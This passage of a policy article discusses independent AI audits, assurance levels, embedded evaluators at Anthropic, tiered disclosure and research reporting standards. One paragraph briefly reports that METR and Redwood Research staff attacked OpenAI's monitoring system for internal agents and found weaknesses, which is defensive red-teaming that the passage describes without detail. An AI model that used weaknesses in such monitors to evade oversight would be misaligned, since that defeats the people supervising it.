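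The broadest proposal is a draft by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reports that it includes independent safety audits, incident reports and whistleblower protections. It would also override state laws on model development for three years. If that provision applied to the laws in California, New York and Illinois, the public could lose some state disclosures in exchange for national ones. Whether that would be an improvement depends on details on which the sponsors were still seeking comment.

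### What could an auditor confirm?

Disclosure has limited value if nobody can check it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits in which experts see a company's confidential information and publish conclusions that others can rely on. It compares this with financial auditing. Because some audits justify much more confidence than others, the paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The last column of the table applies the levels to a hypothetical company's claim that it has no model stronger than the one it sells.

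| Level | What the audit involves | Could it confirm the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit of a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | No. The auditor can test only the model it receives |
| AAL-2 | More confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a wider look at the company | Partly. The auditor could look for another large training run in computing records and ask staff about it |
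| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust, across more of the company | More firmly, though some deception might still succeed |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checking that can rule out significant deception by the company | Yes, within the scope of the audit |

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the best of current practice and recommend it as a minimum. They want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible, so nobody can give the public a guarantee that would settle the question about unreleased models.

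Illinois will be the first state to require audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). But its auditors will check whether companies comply with the law, so a company that writes a vague framework and follows it could pass. Brundage and colleagues similarly warn that audits without good standards could become a "checkbox exercise".

Even a careful auditor may not be able to predict how a model will behave outside the test. Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research told NPR that results often reveal little beyond the specific settings of the test (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, thinks the results become less accurate as testers move from single models to groups of agents. Auditors can still establish whether a company ran the tests it says it ran and whether it left out bad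 results.

An auditor who depends on a company for income may also become reluctant to criticise it. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also propose standard contract terms, which would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor, and urgently call for payment methods that reduce auditors' dependence on the companies they examine. These are sensible ideas, but many of the proposal's dozens of contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI and could benefit from more audits.

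Academic safety research needs more checking as well. In a pilot for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026), none of ten alignment papers cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Navaie coded the papers alone, and with only ten papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as about 28%.

### Have embedded evaluators made a difference?

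In September 2026, Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman quickly said OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators would be able to follow a model during development, talk to staff, and investigate problems that a few days of testing would miss.

Anthropic was the first company to act. Reuters reported on 15 October (*Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*) that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly challenge a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

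Anthropic plans three levels of access for evaluators, and most will get less than METR, which is at the highest level. At the lowest, evaluators study a narrow question and need permission to publish. At the middle level, they get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, started at the lowest level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

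Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture could still do honest work, but readers would have good reason to trust METR's findings more if METR funds its own work. METR seems able to do so, since its *Updates* reports that it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months before August.

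The same page shows that outside review has continued since the promises. METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November. Between those dates, it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, and had found several new weaknesses. Outsiders could not have discovered such weaknesses alone. But METR had done a similar exercise at Anthropic in March and had reviewed the company's risk reports since 2025, so these publications don't show that embedding evaluators made this work possible.

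OpenAI wrote in an October post that it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors, as CNBC reported. Technology executives also promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator when they signed the voluntary accord that Trump presented in September. But the companies still choose who examines them and can end a voluntary arrangement.

### Can companies disclose more without helping rivals or criminals?

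Companies have good reason to withhold some information, such as training methods or details that could help somebody plan a biological attack. Letting more people see confidential information also creates more places to steal it from. METR reported two security incidents in August, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but companies will reasonably want such organisations to improve their security before giving them model weights.

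One response to these objections is tiered disclosure, in which a company gives different versions of a document to different people. Navaie proposes four levels for safety research, to protect both commercial secrets and information that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full audit report to the company's board and, in some cases, regulators, and a summary or redacted version to the public.

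A company that tests whether a model can help make a biological weapon could publish the test date, the overall result, and the names of the model and the tester. Approved researchers could see the method and compare the results with those of human experts. An auditor with suitable security could read the questions and answers. The public would know that somebody outside the company had seen the evidence, without learning how to make a weapon.

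Under such a system, companies will be tempted to put anything embarrassing in the secret version. California requires a company to keep the original document for five years and, as far as secrecy allows, to describe the type of information it removed from the public version and explain why. Letting evaluators challenge redactions publicly, as METR can at Anthropic, adds some pressure not to remove too much. Sometimes, however, protecting trade secrets will conflict with disclosing risks. A person familiar with evaluators' past dealings with the companies told Reuters that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risks.

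### How could academic research become less dated?

Gringras and Salahshoor's audit comes with VERSIO-AI, a proposed checklist for reporting tests of AI models. Medicine already has checklists for clinical trials, diagnostic tools and prediction models that use AI. Gringras and Salahshoor found that none of these covers the most common type of study, in which researchers give an existing language model a practical task and record how well it does. VERSIO-AI is meant to fill this gap and be used alongside the medical checklists. Gringras and Salahshoor describe version 1.2 as a candidate and opened it to public comment for 60 days.

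The table shows how better reporting could change a hypothetical paper published in December 2026. It uses details the audit often found missing.

| Detail | Original version | Clearer version |
|---|---|---|
| Model | "ChatGPT" | GPT-4o, with the exact version |
| Test date | Not given | 12–16 January 2026 |
| Settings | Not given | No web search; full instructions in an appendix |
| Better models | Not mentioned | GPT-5.2 was available, but the researchers did not test it |
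| Conclusion | "AI cannot reliably check drug interactions" | GPT-4o without web search missed 30 of 100 known interactions |

A reader of the clearer version can see that the result was 11 months old on publication and that a stronger model existed at the time. Adding these details takes researchers almost no effort. But it would not make the study newer, and researchers could disclose everything required and still write a headline-friendly conclusion about AI in general. To prevent this, journals would have to return papers whose conclusions went beyond the model tested.

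Testing newer models takes money and access. SB 53 sets out plans for CalCompute, a public computing service that would go ahead only if the state funds it and would ideally belong to the University of California. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Our Priorities* calls for generous funding of the National AI Research Resource, whose pilot already supports some academics. The Trahan–Obernolte draft would add a programme for public and private laboratories to evaluate AI systems together, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

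Public computing resources would help academics run models whose weights are available, but not GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI keeps its weights private. To use such models, universities need either funding to pay the company's prices or free access from the company. Funding better protects researchers' independence, particularly if a public funder distributes it, because a company that gives away access can favour researchers it likes. Neither option gives access to unreleased models without a separate agreement.

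Researchers could also plan to repeat their tests. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit findings should state the conditions under which they remain valid and expire automatically when those conditions change. A similar rule would work for many academic papers. A grant could reserve money to rerun the main test six and twelve months later, with the original questions and, where possible, the original model as a comparison. For this to work well, companies would need to keep old models available to researchers. Repeating a set of exam questions would also be much easier than repeating a trial with hundreds of patients.

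### Can rules improve what reaches the public?

Most of these rules only require companies to publish information on their websites or send it to a regulator. California also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they made them in good faith and the statements were reasonable at the time. Even if that law had been in force, it would not have covered the OpenAI posts about Erdős, because claims about solving old mathematics problems don't concern catastrophic risk.

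Reporters could more easily pass on the right details if those details always appeared in the same place. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to have a standard structure that gives the scope, the level of assurance and the reasons for the conclusions. Companies and universities could similarly open press releases with one sentence naming the model, the test date and who ran the test.

This would cost little to test before anyone made it compulsory. Researchers could give some people an ordinary news story about an AI study and others the same story with that sentence added, then ask both groups what current models can do. If the answers didn't differ, more disclosure requirements of this kind would probably be a waste of time.
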